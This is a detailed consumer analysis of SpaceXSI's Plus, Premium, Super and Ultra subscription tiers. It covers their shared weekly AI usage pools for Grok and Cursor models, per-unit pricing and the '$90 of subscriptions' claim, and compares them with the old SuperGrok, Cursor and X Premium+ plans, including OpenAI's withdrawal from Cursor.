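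## How much AI use each tier buys

For people who mostly use Grok and Composer, the main difference between Premium, Super and Ultra is the size of the weekly usage pool. Buyers can use the official multipliers to work out which tier offers the most AI use per dollar, but they have to try a tier to find out how long its weekly allowance lasts.

### What draws on the pool

Each paid tier has a single usage pool for all its AI products. According to Cursor's *Models & Pricing*, Grok Bot and Grok's chat, voice, image and video features draw on this pool. Coding with Cursor models does too, whether the agent runs in the editor, in a terminal or on remote servers. Grok Build probably also counts. SpaceXSI doesn't list it among the products that share the pool, but promises Super subscribers higher Grok Build usage, and Grok Build counted towards the earlier SuperGrok pool.

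Third-party models and calls to the Grok API don't use the pool. Requests made with a subscriber's own API key use neither the pool nor prepaid credit.

API calls don't count towards a subscriber's usage on the new tiers. People who used the earlier SuperGrok pool may expect them to, because xAI listed the API among the products in its usage breakdown in July 2026. Developers usually pay for API calls with prepaid credits bought in the developer console, according to xAI's *Key Information*. These credits are separate from the top-ups for The X Subscription, so a subscriber who uses both may have two balances to watch.

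Programmers can also spend prepaid credit without meaning to, because Cursor charges for any third-party models that helper agents use, even when the menu still shows Grok.

The pool refills once a week, and any unused part of it is lost at the reset. The Usage page of the Grok dashboard shows how much of the pool the subscriber has used, the date of the next reset and any prepaid credit. Cursor's editor settings also show the remaining usage.

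Both companies say the weekly refill keeps one heavy day from using up a whole month's allowance. It also prevents people from saving unused allowance for a busy period. Pools on an old Cursor plan last a month, so a programmer who works intensively one week in four can use the whole allowance in that week. On the new tiers, the same programmer gets only that week's pool, which is less than a quarter of the month's total.

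### How quickly different models use it up

SpaceXSI's pricing page gives no rates for chat, voice, images or video. For coding, Cursor publishes each model's price per million tokens for use beyond the pool. According to Cursor's *Usage-based charges*, included usage counts at the same rates, so buyers can compare how quickly each model uses up the pool.

| Cursor model | New input | Cached input | Output | Example job |
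|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $2.50 | $0.33 |
| Grok 4.7, 4.6 or 4.5 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $6.00 | $1.10 |
| Composer 2.5, Fast mode | $3.00 | $0.50 | $15.00 | $1.95 |
| Grok 4.7 or 4.6, Fast mode | $4.00 | $1.00 | $12.00 | $2.20 |
| Grok 4.5, Fast mode | $4.00 | $1.00 | $18.00 | $2.50 |

The last column uses the same job as before, in which an agent reads 400,000 tokens and writes 50,000, assuming no cached input and no request over 256,000 tokens. At standard speed, a pool covers more than three times as many of these jobs on Composer 2.5 as on Grok.

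Cached input is text the model has already processed and can reuse. Coding agents reuse a lot of it because they send the model much of the same material at every step. If 300,000 of the 400,000 input tokens were cached, the job would cost $0.65 on Grok 4.7 instead of $1.10. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Why is my Cursor Pro usage limit much lower* gives caching as one reason two customers with similar token counts can run out of usage at very different times.

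Fast mode can cancel much of the benefit of a bigger pool. A Premium subscriber who runs Grok 4.7 only in Fast mode gets just twice as many jobs from the pool as a Plus subscriber, who is limited to standard speed. With Composer 2.5, Fast mode costs six times as much as standard speed, so the Premium subscriber would get a third fewer jobs than the Plus subscriber.

Grok Bot can also use a lot of the pool because it works unattended. In the forum thread *Grok Bot Ultra users*, from before the launch, a customer had used 99% of a weekly allowance in three days. The advice in the thread was to start a new conversation for each task, since every turn in a long conversation uses more of the allowance, and to run recurring jobs less often. A job that runs every 15 minutes starts 96 times a day. Another tip was to hand programming work to Cursor's cloud agents, which then drew on a separate Cursor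 allowance. That no longer helps on the new tiers, because cloud agents and Grok Bot share one pool.

### The price of a unit of usage

The official multipliers let readers compare the tiers' prices without knowing the size of any pool. In the table below, one unit is a month's worth of the Plus tier's weekly pool.

| Tier | Price per month | Units | Price per unit | Price of each extra unit over the tier below |
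|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | $8 | 1 | $8.00 | – |
| Premium | $30 | 4 | $7.50 | $7.33 |
| Super | $100 | 15 | $6.67 | $6.36 |
| Ultra | $200 | 50 | $4.00 | $2.86 |

SpaceXSI's announcement, its pricing page and Cursor's documentation all list 50 units for Ultra. Some accounts list 20, possibly because the old Cursor Ultra plan had 20 times the usage of Cursor Pro. With 20 units, Ultra would cost $10 per unit, making it the worst value of the four tiers.

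The last column divides the extra price of a tier by the extra units it provides. For example, moving from Super to Ultra costs $100 more and adds 35 units, so each extra unit costs $2.86. Annual billing lowers every price by one sixth, so it doesn't change which tier is cheapest per unit.

Premium gives about as much AI use per dollar as Plus, so the better reasons to upgrade are its features, such as third-party models, Grok Bot and a timeline without ads. Super gives modestly more use per dollar. Only Ultra gives much more, with more than three times Super's usage for twice the price, which makes it a good deal for someone who regularly runs out on Super.

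These prices apply only to people who use the whole pool. An Ultra subscriber who uses 15 units pays $13.33 per unit, while a Super subscriber who uses 15 pays $6.67 per unit. Ultra costs less per unit used than a fully used Super subscription only when the subscriber uses more than 30 units, or 60% of the Ultra pool.

Subscribers can use the same ratios to check whether their tier is larger than they need. Plus includes enough usage for Premium subscribers whose meter stays below 25% every week. Super subscribers could manage with Premium's pool if they stay below about 27%, and Ultra subscribers could manage with Super's if they stay below 30%. The heaviest week determines whether the smaller tier is enough, because unused usage doesn't carry over.

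### Estimating the size of the Plus pool

SpaceXSI and Cursor have not published the size of the Plus pool in dollars, tokens or requests. In July 2026, Cursor also made the pools on its old plans harder to measure by switching the usage page from dollars to token counts. Bingojr (2026) complained about the switch in *Usage Page $$ to Token Amount?*, and a staff member replied that it was deliberate. The staff member explained that the dollar amounts had confused people on individual plans because they were often higher than the price of the plan. This suggests that many subscribers received more AI use than the same money would have bought at Cursor's rates.

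The old plans allow a rough estimate. Judging by one customer's dashboard, Cursor Ultra included about $990 a month of Cursor model use. SpaceXSI promises at least twice as much coding usage with its own models on each new tier as on the comparable Cursor plan, which would be at least $1,980 a month on Ultra. Dividing by 50 gives about $40 a month for Plus, or $9 a week. That would cover eight of the example jobs a week on Grok 4.7, or 28 on Composer 2.5, if the subscriber used the pool for nothing else. Premium would have about $37 a week.

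This estimate could be far off. It relies on one customer's report about an old plan and a promise that sets only a minimum, and the company may have changed its limits since. TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) reports that users made the accusation in early November, after the company cut Grok Bot usage. One of them had run out four days early and asked Musk for a reset. TechRadar's *Elon Musk throttled Grok Bot after its usage costs became ‘unsustainably high’* reports that Musk blamed usage costs. The complaint shows that at least one user's allowance lasted less than half a week, but not how much work it covered.

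The multipliers do not protect buyers from such cuts. If SpaceXSI halved every pool, Ultra would still have 50 times the usage of Plus. Buyers also cannot use the multipliers to compare The X Subscription with a rival's plan, since "15 times Plus" could be more or less than the allowance another company sells for $100.

Current subscribers can use the multipliers to estimate which tier they need. If a Plus subscriber working at a steady pace runs out after two days, a full week at that pace would take 3.5 units, so Premium's four should be just enough if the models and settings stay the same. Subscribers can also estimate the pool's value in dollars. If a job that costs $1.10 at Cursor's rates moves the meter from 10% to 15%, the whole pool is worth about $22 a week. A larger set of jobs would give a more reliable estimate, because rounding the percentage can cause a large error on a small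 job.

### When the pool runs out

Cursor shows a notification in the editor when a subscriber reaches the limit. It does not switch the subscriber to a weaker model or slow down requests to make the allowance last. The subscriber can wait for the weekly reset, upgrade, or continue on prepaid credit.

Credit pays for Cursor models at the rates in the table above and, on Premium and higher tiers, for third-party models. Subscribers pay for credit upfront, so there is no bill for extra usage at the end of the month. Each top-up expires after 365 days.

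Auto Top-up, which is off by default, buys more credit whenever the balance falls below an amount the subscriber chooses. Subscribers can also set a monthly limit on extra usage, which applies even if they still have credit. Cursor warns that the limit does not take effect instantly, so spending may briefly go over it.

If a subscriber turns off Auto Top-up, extra usage stops only after both the pool and any existing credit have run out, according to Cursor. Someone who buys $50 of credit for Claude could therefore spend part of it on Grok after emptying the pool. A low monthly limit would reduce this risk but also restrict Claude use, because the same limit covers both.

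For regular heavy use, upgrading is usually cheaper than buying credit. A Plus subscriber who spends more than $22 a month on extra use of Cursor models would pay less on Premium, as long as Premium's larger pool covers that use. The same applies to Premium subscribers who spend more than $70 a month on extra use and Super subscribers who spend more than $100. Spending on third-party models doesn't count towards these amounts, because no tier includes them. A subscriber who pays monthly can also move up for one busy month and go back down.

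### A week in which coding uses up the pool

Suppose a Premium subscriber's pool refills on Monday morning. Each coding job on Grok 4.7 uses 3% of it, about what the estimate above implies. Chatting with Grok and making a few images uses 2% a day.

| Day | Coding jobs | Used for coding | Used for chat and images | Total used so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8 | 24% | 2% | 26% |
| Tuesday | 10 | 30% | 2% | 58% |
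| Wednesday | 11 | 33% | 2% | 93% |
| Thursday morning | 2 | 6% | 1% | 100% |

Chat and images have used only 7% of the pool, but the subscriber has no included usage left for them or for Grok Bot until Monday. With separate SuperGrok and Cursor plans, the coding would not have counted against chatbot usage. SpaceXSI does not state on its pricing page whether the subscriber can still chat within the free limits, as was possible with the earlier SuperGrok pool.

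The subscriber still has ten coding jobs to finish by Friday. They would cost $11 in prepaid credit on Grok 4.7, or $3.25 on Composer 2.5. Ten extra jobs every week on Grok would add about $48 a month, less than the extra $70 for Super. Twenty a week would add about $95, so Super would be cheaper.

Using Composer from the start of the week could make both unnecessary. Each Composer job would take about 0.9% of the pool. If the subscriber gave Composer 20 of the week's 41 jobs and Grok the other 21, coding would take about 81%. Chat and images would take another 14% over seven days, so the pool would last until Monday. This works only if Composer can do its jobs well enough without many more tokens or repeated attempts.

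## Whether Premium replaces $90 of subscriptions

In its launch announcement, SpaceXSI describes the $30 Premium tier as "The benefits of SuperGrok, Cursor Pro, and X Premium+, previously $90/month combined". The $90 is the sum of the old monthly list prices of $30 for SuperGrok, $20 for Cursor Pro and $40 for X Premium+. Someone who paid for all three would save $60 a month, or two thirds, by moving to Premium.

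X Premium+, SuperGrok and Cursor Pro do add up to $90, but most buyers didn't need all three. X Premium+ very likely included SuperGrok already, so X Premium+ and Cursor Pro gave the same benefits for $60. Half of the advertised saving therefore comes from counting SuperGrok separately. At $30, Premium still costs half as much as X Premium+ and Cursor Pro together.

### How strong the evidence for the overlap is

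In April 2026, Mark recorded that X's signup page already advertised SuperGrok as part of the $40 price. Six months later, SpaceXSI counted SuperGrok's $30 a second time. Other guides to the old plans also include SuperGrok. iGeeksBlog's *What Is X/Twitter Premium?* lists it among the features exclusive to X Premium+, and SupaBird's *X Premium vs free* describes "SuperGrok-equivalent AI access". Amplifying's entry on the programming tool Grok Build lists X Premium+, SuperGrok and SuperGrok Heavy as plans with undisclosed quotas during the beta.

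The best evidence still on an official page is that Cursor gives SuperGrok, X Premium+ and Cursor Pro subscribers the same Grok Bot allowance. Because subscribers can't combine these allowances, someone paying $90 for all three gets no more Grok Bot usage than someone paying $20 for Cursor Pro alone. This rule doesn't cover Grok's chat or image limits, but it would be odd for the company to treat SuperGrok and X Premium+ as equal for its newest product and not for the older ones.

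aihubinfo (2026) warned buyers in April not to treat X Premium+ and SuperGrok as interchangeable, because the amount of Grok use could depend on where they paid. xAI never published the limits, so nobody outside the company could check whether they were equal. If X Premium+ had a lower limit, a heavy Grok user had a reason to buy both.

Some X Premium+ subscribers may also have bought SuperGrok without realising they already had it. According to xAI, the benefits of X Premium+ reach only the Grok account linked to the subscriber's X account. Someone who signed in to Grok with an Apple or Google login could have paid for X Premium+ and still seen the free version. xAI says this mix-up is common. Anyone still paying for both old plans can connect the two accounts, check that Grok recognises the X subscription, and decide whether the separate SuperGrok plan adds anything.

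### The case for the $90 figure

The three prices were real, and a customer could have signed up for all three plans the day before the launch and paid $90 a month. In its announcement, SpaceXSI gives this combined price but doesn't claim that a typical customer paid it.

The full sum was also once a fair description of what the benefits cost. In February 2025, Neowin reported, SuperGrok was still separate from X Premium+, so a programmer who wanted Grok's reasoning features, Cursor Pro and an X timeline without ads had to buy three plans. "Previously" is accurate for that period, but most people reading an announcement in October 2026 would take it to mean the prices just before the launch, when the plans had already overlapped for at least six months.

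It is hard to tell how many people ever paid the full $90. Social Media Today reported that SpaceX's stock market filing listed about 4.4 million subscribers to X Premium and X Premium+, and about 1.9 million to SuperGrok, SuperGrok Lite and SuperGrok Heavy. The first figure includes everyone on the $8 plan. The filing's total of 6.3 million paid subscribers is the sum of the two figures, so it doesn't show how many people had both kinds of subscription. Since a $90 customer needed SuperGrok, X Premium+ and Cursor Pro, the group must have been much smaller than 1.9 million.

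Some buyers saw SuperGrok and Cursor Pro as alternatives. *Cursor Pro and SuperGrok usage comparison*, a post by the blogger deepakness, concluded that Cursor Pro gave about 9% more Grok 4.5 tokens per dollar. A programmer who chose Cursor Pro for this reason paid $20 and had no reason to spend another $30 on SuperGrok unless they also wanted the chatbot's other features.

### How the press and subscribers reacted

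Early coverage mostly repeated the figure. Kanchwala attributed it to the company and softened it slightly, writing that the benefits "previously cost about $90 separately". Smith focused more on convenience, describing SpaceX's aim as a single charge for a coding tool, a chatbot and a social media account. A single charge is a different benefit from a lower price, and it matters little to someone who uses only one of the products.

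Subscribers had complained about overlapping plans even before the launch. In the Cursor forum thread *The annual Ultra discount now works against the people who prepaid*, a customer who had paid for a year of Cursor Ultra, at the equivalent of $160 a month, objected that SuperGrok Heavy subscribers now got the same plan free. The complaint was about more expensive plans, but the offer shows why adding up list prices can mislead. While it ran, two plans with a combined list price of $500 cost $300.

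### What five kinds of buyer pay

The saving depends on which old plans a person would otherwise have bought. The table compares five cases with the Premium tier, which costs $30 a month or $300 a year. A minus sign means Premium is cheaper.

| Old plans | Old price per month | Change with Premium | Old price per year | Change with Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGrok, Cursor Pro and X Premium+ | $90 | −$60 | $887 | −$587 |
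| X Premium+ and Cursor Pro | $60 | −$30 | $587 | −$287 |
| X Premium+ alone | $40 | −$10 | $395 | −$95 |
| SuperGrok alone | $30 | $0 | $300 | $0 |
| Cursor Pro alone | $20 | +$10 | $192 | +$108 |

Annual billing lowers the first buyer's savings from 67% to 66% and the second's from 50% to 49%, though the annual price for Cursor Pro is less certain than the others.

The second row is the fairest test of SpaceXSI's claim, because it leaves out the duplicate SuperGrok plan but keeps all three products. A saving of $360 a year at monthly prices is still large. For someone who wants X without ads, uses Grok and codes with Cursor's own models, Premium is a better deal than the old plans.

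X Premium+ subscribers pay $10 less even if they never open Cursor, and they keep an ad-free X timeline and access to Grok.

A SuperGrok subscriber pays the same as before and now also gets Cursor and the X features. People who only want the chatbot gain little from this. They will be more affected by how long the new pool lasts and whether Grok slows down at busy times.

Someone who only wants Cursor Pro pays 50% more on Premium ($30 instead of $20) and loses the $20 of third-party use that Pro included. SpaceXSI's announcement also claims that customers get all the products for "roughly" what a comparable plan for one of them used to cost. That is true for SuperGrok and X Premium+, but not for Cursor Pro. The Plus tier would save this buyer $12 a month, but only if they can work with its four models and fixed settings.

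Many people would have bought a different combination of plans. SuperGrok and Cursor Pro together cost $50 a month, so a programmer with no interest in X saves $20 a month by buying Premium instead. The $8 X Premium plan and Cursor Pro together cost $28, so Premium costs $2 more and provides far better access to Grok and a timeline without ads.

That cheaper X plan matters because X Premium+ is the largest part of the $90. According to SupaBird, the $8 plan already included most of the advantages that help an account grow. Adobe likewise advises that Basic or X Premium may be enough for people competing for attention on X. Someone who took this advice would not have paid $40 for X Premium+, so the full $40 is not a saving for them. New subscribers also didn't always pay list price. Mark mentions promotions such as half price for two months.

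### Which benefits carry over

SpaceXSI's claim also depends on Premium including "the benefits" of the three old plans. It includes most of them, but not all.

| Benefit | Old plan | Premium tier |
|---|---|---|
| Grok chat, voice, images and video | SuperGrok | Yes, from a pool shared with Cursor |
| Grok Build | SuperGrok | Yes |
| Several AI agents working on one question | SuperGrok | Not mentioned |
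| Priority at busy times | SuperGrok | Listed only from Super |
| Cursor models with adjustable settings | Cursor Pro | Yes, from the shared pool |
| Third-party models in Cursor | Cursor Pro, $20 included | Available, paid separately |
| Grok Bot | All three, with its own allowance | Yes, from the shared pool |
| X timeline without ads | X Premium+ | Yes |
| Higher ranking for replies | X Premium+ | Yes |
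| Articles and Radar | X Premium+ | Very likely |
| Eligibility for creator payments | X Premium+ | Very likely |

#### Grok

The clearest loss for SuperGrok subscribers is priority at busy times, which SpaceXSI now lists only for the $100 Super tier and above. Premium's faster chat responses may partly make up for this on an ordinary day, but SpaceXSI doesn't promise Premium subscribers priority when the service is crowded.

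SpaceXSI's pricing page doesn't mention the multi-agent mode either. The announcement promises SuperGrok's benefits without exceptions, so the company may just have left the mode out of a short list. Anyone who relies on it can check by paying for one month of Premium before committing to a year.

#### Cursor and Grok Bot

Cursor Pro subscribers can still choose how long a model reasons and how fast it runs, but they lose the included third-party use and a pool reserved for coding.

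Premium's shared pool may or may not be as large as the old SuperGrok and Cursor Pro pools combined. Using figures from a post on X, deepakness puts monthly Grok 4.5 usage at about 716 million tokens on Cursor Pro and 988 million on SuperGrok. These totals look too high. Even if every token were cached input, 716 million would cost $358 at Cursor's rates, more than twice the earlier estimate for Premium's whole monthly pool. The ratio between the plans may be more reliable because both numbers come from the same post.

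By that ratio, the SuperGrok pool was about 1.4 times the size of Cursor Pro's, so the two together were about 2.4 times the size of Pro's alone. SpaceXSI promises at least twice Cursor Pro's coding usage on Premium. If Premium offered only that minimum, a subscriber who had used up both old pools would get about 16% less. But if the post was written before Cursor doubled Pro's pool in July, the two old pools together were about 1.7 times the size of Pro's new pool after the change, and Premium would give more. Current subscribers with both plans can find out only by comparing their own usage.

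Premium also includes Grok Bot, which is not counted in the $90 sum. This is less of an advantage than it looks, because Cursor now also provides Grok Bot with each of the three old plans, where it doesn't use up the allowance for chat or coding.

#### Ads, replies, handles and payments on X

Premium matches X Premium+ on ads, as far as the company's descriptions allow a comparison. In 2025, Neowin listed replies among the ad-free areas of X Premium+, but X now warns on its help pages of some ads there. If this was a real change, X made it to the old plan too, so it doesn't count against the new tier.

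SpaceXSI promises Premium subscribers a "Higher reply boost" than on Plus. X Premium+ had the largest boost of the old plans, and Premium subscribers probably still get the highest one, since SpaceXSI lists no bigger boost for Super or Ultra. The boost could have less effect than before, however. Premium costs less than X Premium+, which was $40, and if the lower price attracts more subscribers, more accounts will compete for the top places under a popular post.

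The "Preferred @handle" may be an addition, since SupaBird doesn't list handles among the features of X Premium+. An @handle is the name that identifies an account on X, and short or common ones are often taken. SpaceXSI doesn't explain on its pricing page which names are available, how subscribers claim one or whether they can keep it after cancelling. Until it does, a particular handle is a poor reason to subscribe.

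Creators should still be eligible to earn money from their posts. X Premium+ included everything in the $8 plan, which already offered this, and "Get paid to post" is in SpaceXSI's list of X features. The list doesn't include a higher rate of pay on Premium. Plus also has the checkmark and the creator tools, so someone who subscribes only to earn money on X may want to check whether the $8 tier qualifies before paying $30.

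## Value for money against each old plan

SpaceXSI's launch announcement promises that each comparable new tier gives more usage per dollar than the plan it replaces, and that each includes at least twice as much coding usage with the company's own models as the comparable Cursor plan. Cursor lists which tier it considers comparable to each of its old plans, so the prices can be compared, but the sizes of the usage pools are unknown.

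| Old Cursor plan | Comparable tier | Change in price | Usage per dollar if the pool exactly doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, $20 | Premium, $30 | +50% | 1.33 times |
| Pro+, $60 | Super, $100 | +67% | 1.2 times |
| Cursor Ultra, $200 | Ultra, $200 | None | 2 times |

Premium, for example, would give twice the usage for 1.5 times the price, or 1.33 times as much usage for the same money. So if the second promise is true, the first is also true for Cursor models. The gains are slightly smaller for people who pay yearly (1.28, 1.15 and 1.92 times), because Cursor's old annual discount was larger.

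Some subscribers would do better with a cheaper tier than the one Cursor pairs with their old plan. Premium's pool is 4/15 the size of Super's. If Super's pool is at least twice the size of Pro+'s, Premium has at least 53% of Pro+'s pool for half the price. Similarly, Super has at least 60% of Cursor Ultra's pool for half the price.

### Twice which pool?

In July 2026 Cursor doubled the usage pool for its own models on all three old plans. SpaceXSI does not specify whether "twice as much" counts from the pool before or after that increase. If it counts from the smaller pool, a tier with exactly double that amount would give the same Cursor-model usage as the old plan does now. That usage per dollar would then fall by 33% for Pro subscribers and 40% for Pro+ subscribers, and stay the same for Cursor Ultra subscribers.

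SpaceXSI very probably meant the larger pool. In the forum thread *Will 2x first party be removed?*, Cursor's staff had described the July increase as permanent. Anyone comparing plans in October would have looked at the old ones as they stood then. The first promise also supports this reading, because if the new tiers only doubled the smaller pool, none would give more usage per dollar than the plan it replaced.

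### What customers' figures suggest

Some Cursor customers have estimated the value of the Cursor model usage included in their old plans. In CodeJam's *How much is Composer 2.5 subsidized in Cursor?*, a blogger who had used mostly Composer for a month put it at ten times the price of Pro, or about $200. A customer in *How much usage is available on the $200 subscription?* gave the same figure for Pro and $400 for Pro+. Another customer in that thread estimated $990 for Ultra.

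These figures probably all predate the July increase. The blog post is from June, and staff in the forum thread still call the pool "Auto and Composer", a name Cursor dropped when Grok 4.5 came out. The table below doubles each estimate to get the pool since July, then doubles it again to get the smallest new pool that would satisfy SpaceXSI's promise. The last column divides that minimum by the tier's official multiplier.

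| Old plan | Estimated monthly pool before July | Pool since July | Smallest new pool | Size of the Plus pool this requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $200 | $400 | $800 | $200 |
| Pro+ | $400 | $800 | $1,600 | $107 |
| Cursor Ultra | $990 | $1,980 | $3,960 | $79 |

There is only one Plus pool, so it would have to be worth at least $200 a month for the promise to hold on all three tiers. Ultra, with 50 times as much, would then include $10,000 of use a month for $200. That is hard to believe, since the company cut Grok Bot usage in November because of its cost. Either the estimate for Pro is too high, or SpaceXSI counted from the smaller pool, or Premium does not give twice as much as Pro.

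In *Question about First-party models pool limits*, staff described Cursor Ultra as about 20 times Pro in total, which fits the first explanation. If the same ratio held for the Cursor-model pool alone, Pro's pool since July was worth about $99, and a Plus pool of $79 would be enough to keep the promise for both Pro and Cursor Ultra. That is about twice the earlier estimate of $40, which left out the July increase. Premium would then have 3.2 times Pro's pool.

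None of this proves that SpaceXSI has kept or broken its promise. A subscriber could test it by running similar jobs on both plans and comparing how far the meters move, but Cursor and SpaceXSI would have to publish the pool sizes to settle the question for all subscribers.

### Sharing the pool with Grok

Subscribers get twice the coding usage only if they use the whole shared pool for coding, leaving none for Grok or Grok Bot.

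If Premium's pool is exactly twice the size of Pro's, a subscriber who uses a quarter of it for Grok has 1.5 times the old coding usage left, at 1.5 times the old price, so coding per dollar is unchanged. The gain in coding per dollar disappears on Super when Grok takes 17% of the pool, and on Ultra when it takes 50%. Someone who bought Cursor only to write code may not value the Grok usage they get in return.

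The weekly refill also matters to people who work in bursts. Even if the new pool totals twice the old one over a month, each week's share is only about 46% of the old monthly pool.

### The cost of losing the third-party allowance

SpaceXSI promises twice the coding usage, but only for its own models. Subscribers who switch lose their old monthly allowance for third-party models ($20 on Pro, $70 on Pro+ and $400 on Cursor Ultra) and pay the API list price for every request to those models.

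The table shows the monthly bill for someone who uses the whole old allowance on Claude and stays within the pool for Cursor models. The last column is for people who mostly use Claude and don't need the larger pools of Super or Ultra.

| Old plan | Claude use | Bill on the old plan | Bill on the comparable tier | Bill on Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | $20 | $50 | $50 |
| Pro+ | $70 | $60 | $170 | $100 |
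| Cursor Ultra | $400 | $200 | $600 | $430 |

A Cursor Ultra subscriber who relies on Claude therefore pays three times as much in total on the new Ultra tier, although the tier itself has the same price, and more than twice as much even on Premium. The increase is smaller for people who use less Claude. Someone who uses $5 of Claude a month goes from paying $20 on Pro to $35 on Premium. Unused prepaid credit also carries over to the next month, unlike the old allowance.

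Cursor now publishes these allowances less clearly. On 24 August, it dropped the "at least $20" wording and removed from its help page a table of each plan's included usage, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Help* (2026).

How much work an allowance covers depends on the model. In Cursor's November price list, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so the example job of 400,000 tokens read and 50,000 written costs $2.60, and Pro's $20 covers seven jobs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 and $10, so the same job costs $1.30 and $20 covers 15. That is only 20 cents more per job than Grok 4.7, so someone who finds Sonnet good enough can move to Premium and keep using Claude at a modest cost.

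People who never use Claude also lose something. In the forum thread *Clarification needed*, staff explained that when a subscriber on an old plan uses up the Cursor-model pool, further Grok and Composer requests draw on the third-party allowance. The subscriber pays extra only after using up that allowance too. Cursor Ultra's $400 third-party allowance therefore gives someone who codes only with Grok a reserve of another $400 of Grok use.

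SpaceXSI's first promise, more usage per dollar, probably still holds if all usage counts, including third-party models. Let *C* be the monthly value of Pro's Cursor-model pool. Pro gives *C* + $20 of use for $20, and Premium gives at least 2*C* for $30. Premium gives more per dollar if

2*C* / 30 > (*C* + 20) / 20,

which is true when *C* is more than $60. The same calculation gives $350 for Pro+ and $400 for Cursor Ultra. The customers' estimates are all above these thresholds, and so is the lower figure of $99 for Pro. But the calculation treats a dollar of Composer as equal to a dollar of Claude, and a programmer who needs Claude for a job would not accept that trade.

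### The mix of models at which switching pays

People who use little of their old plan can lower their Cursor bill by moving to a cheaper tier. Switching to the comparable tier lowers the bill only for people who regularly use up everything in the old plan and pay for more Grok or Composer, because the larger new pool covers use they had been buying separately. They have to weigh this saving against the higher subscription price and the lost allowance.

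For a Pro subscriber, these come to $10 + $20 = $30 a month. Premium is cheaper if the subscriber uses more than $30 of Cursor models beyond Pro's pool, as long as Premium's pool covers the excess. The break-even point is $40 + $70 = $110 for Pro+ and Super, and $400 for the two Ultra plans, which cost the same. Third-party use above the old allowance makes no difference, because the subscriber pays list price for it on either plan.

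The next table applies this to three Pro subscribers who each use $470 worth of model usage a month. Its figures are based on the assumptions that Pro's pool is worth $400, the customers' estimate since July, and that Premium's is twice as large.

| Cursor models | Claude | Bill on Pro | Bill on Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $70 | $70 | $100 |
| $430 | $40 | $70 | $70 |
| $450 | $20 | $70 | $50 |

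At this level of use, switching pays when Cursor models make up more than about 91% of the total. If Pro's pool is smaller than $400, the percentage changes but the $30 threshold doesn't. Subscribers can check their use against that threshold without knowing the pool's size, by adding up the Grok and Composer use in their dashboard after the Cursor-model pool ran out.

These sums leave out the value of Grok and X. Someone with both Cursor Pro and SuperGrok pays $50 a month, the same as Premium plus $20 of Claude. A Cursor Ultra subscriber who uses no third-party models and stays within the pool pays $200 on both the old plan and the new one, so the other products cost nothing extra.

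### OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor

The old allowance is worth less if Cursor loses the models a programmer wants. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed the purchase, OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract to supply models to Cursor. It proposed to shut off access on 12 November and refused to supply any new models before then.

OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract after Musk bought the company, and cited Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI could cancel the Cursor contract only within a limited period after a change of owner, and it gave the longest notice the contract allowed.

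The research firm IDC also saw a commercial motive. A company can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, and Cursor handles many of OpenAI's answers to programming tasks. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) notes that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing them. IDC also expected the withdrawal to help Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

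The shutoff probably did not happen on the planned date. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said in August that the company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter, Euronext reported, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* warned that the date could change. On 23 November Cursor's price list still included many OpenAI models. The newest were GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, with a discount on Sol that ran until 21 November, nine days after the proposed shutoff. Four days later Cursor still named OpenAI as a supplier and listed prices matching Sol, Terra and Luna. It had changed other prices in the meantime, so the page was not just out of date.

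The price list of 23 November suggests that OpenAI's older models were still available then, but a price list is weaker evidence than an announcement from either company. The list had no GPT-6 model, which is consistent with OpenAI's refusal to supply new models. Anyone choosing a plan for its GPT access may want to check the model menu in Cursor first.

If the shutoff happens, programmers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API key, according to IDC. OpenAI charges them directly, and Cursor counts nothing against an individual subscriber's included usage, so the old allowance no longer helps with those costs. The table shows the effect on someone who had used the whole allowance on GPT models.

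| Old plan | GPT use | Bill while the allowance covers GPT | Bill with own API key | Bill on the comparable tier with own API key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | $20 | $40 | $50 |
| Pro+ | $70 | $60 | $130 | $170 |
| Cursor Ultra | $400 | $200 | $600 | $600 |

Pro's advantage over Premium would shrink from $30 to $10 a month, and Cursor Ultra's advantage over the Ultra tier would disappear. Subscribers could still spend the allowance on Claude, Gemini or extra Grok use, so it would be worthless only to those who want only GPT. They seem to be a small minority, since Cursor put OpenAI's share of its user traffic at about 5%.

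Access to Claude in Cursor is safer for now. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. IDC suggested that Anthropic may be supporting Cursor because it has access to SpaceX's computing capacity. IDC also noted that Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude when OpenAI tried to buy that code editor. If Anthropic did the same to Cursor, there would be little reason left to keep an old plan for its third-party allowance.

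### X Premium and the Plus tier

X Premium and Plus both cost $8 a month and have similar features on X, but an annual subscription costs $80 for Plus and $84 for Premium. Plus also includes restricted access to Cursor, so it is the better plan for most people.

The one uncertainty is which plan allows more Grok use. X described X Premium's Grok access only as "enhanced", and SpaceXSI has not published the size of the Plus pool, so an X Premium subscriber who uses the chatbot a lot cannot tell in advance. Any coding in Cursor would also use up some of the Plus pool.

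Cursor also pairs Plus with its Indian Start plan. Start already had the same models and settings, so its subscribers gain the X features and Grok but no additional models. X Basic has no equivalent at its price, because the cheapest paid tier costs $5 a month more.

### SuperGrok Heavy and the Ultra tier

Cursor's list of pairs covers only Cursor plans, so it has no official counterpart to SuperGrok Heavy. Ultra is the nearest match because each is the most expensive individual plan on its price list. Ultra costs $200 a month or $2,000 a year, compared with $300 a month or $3,000 a year for SuperGrok Heavy.

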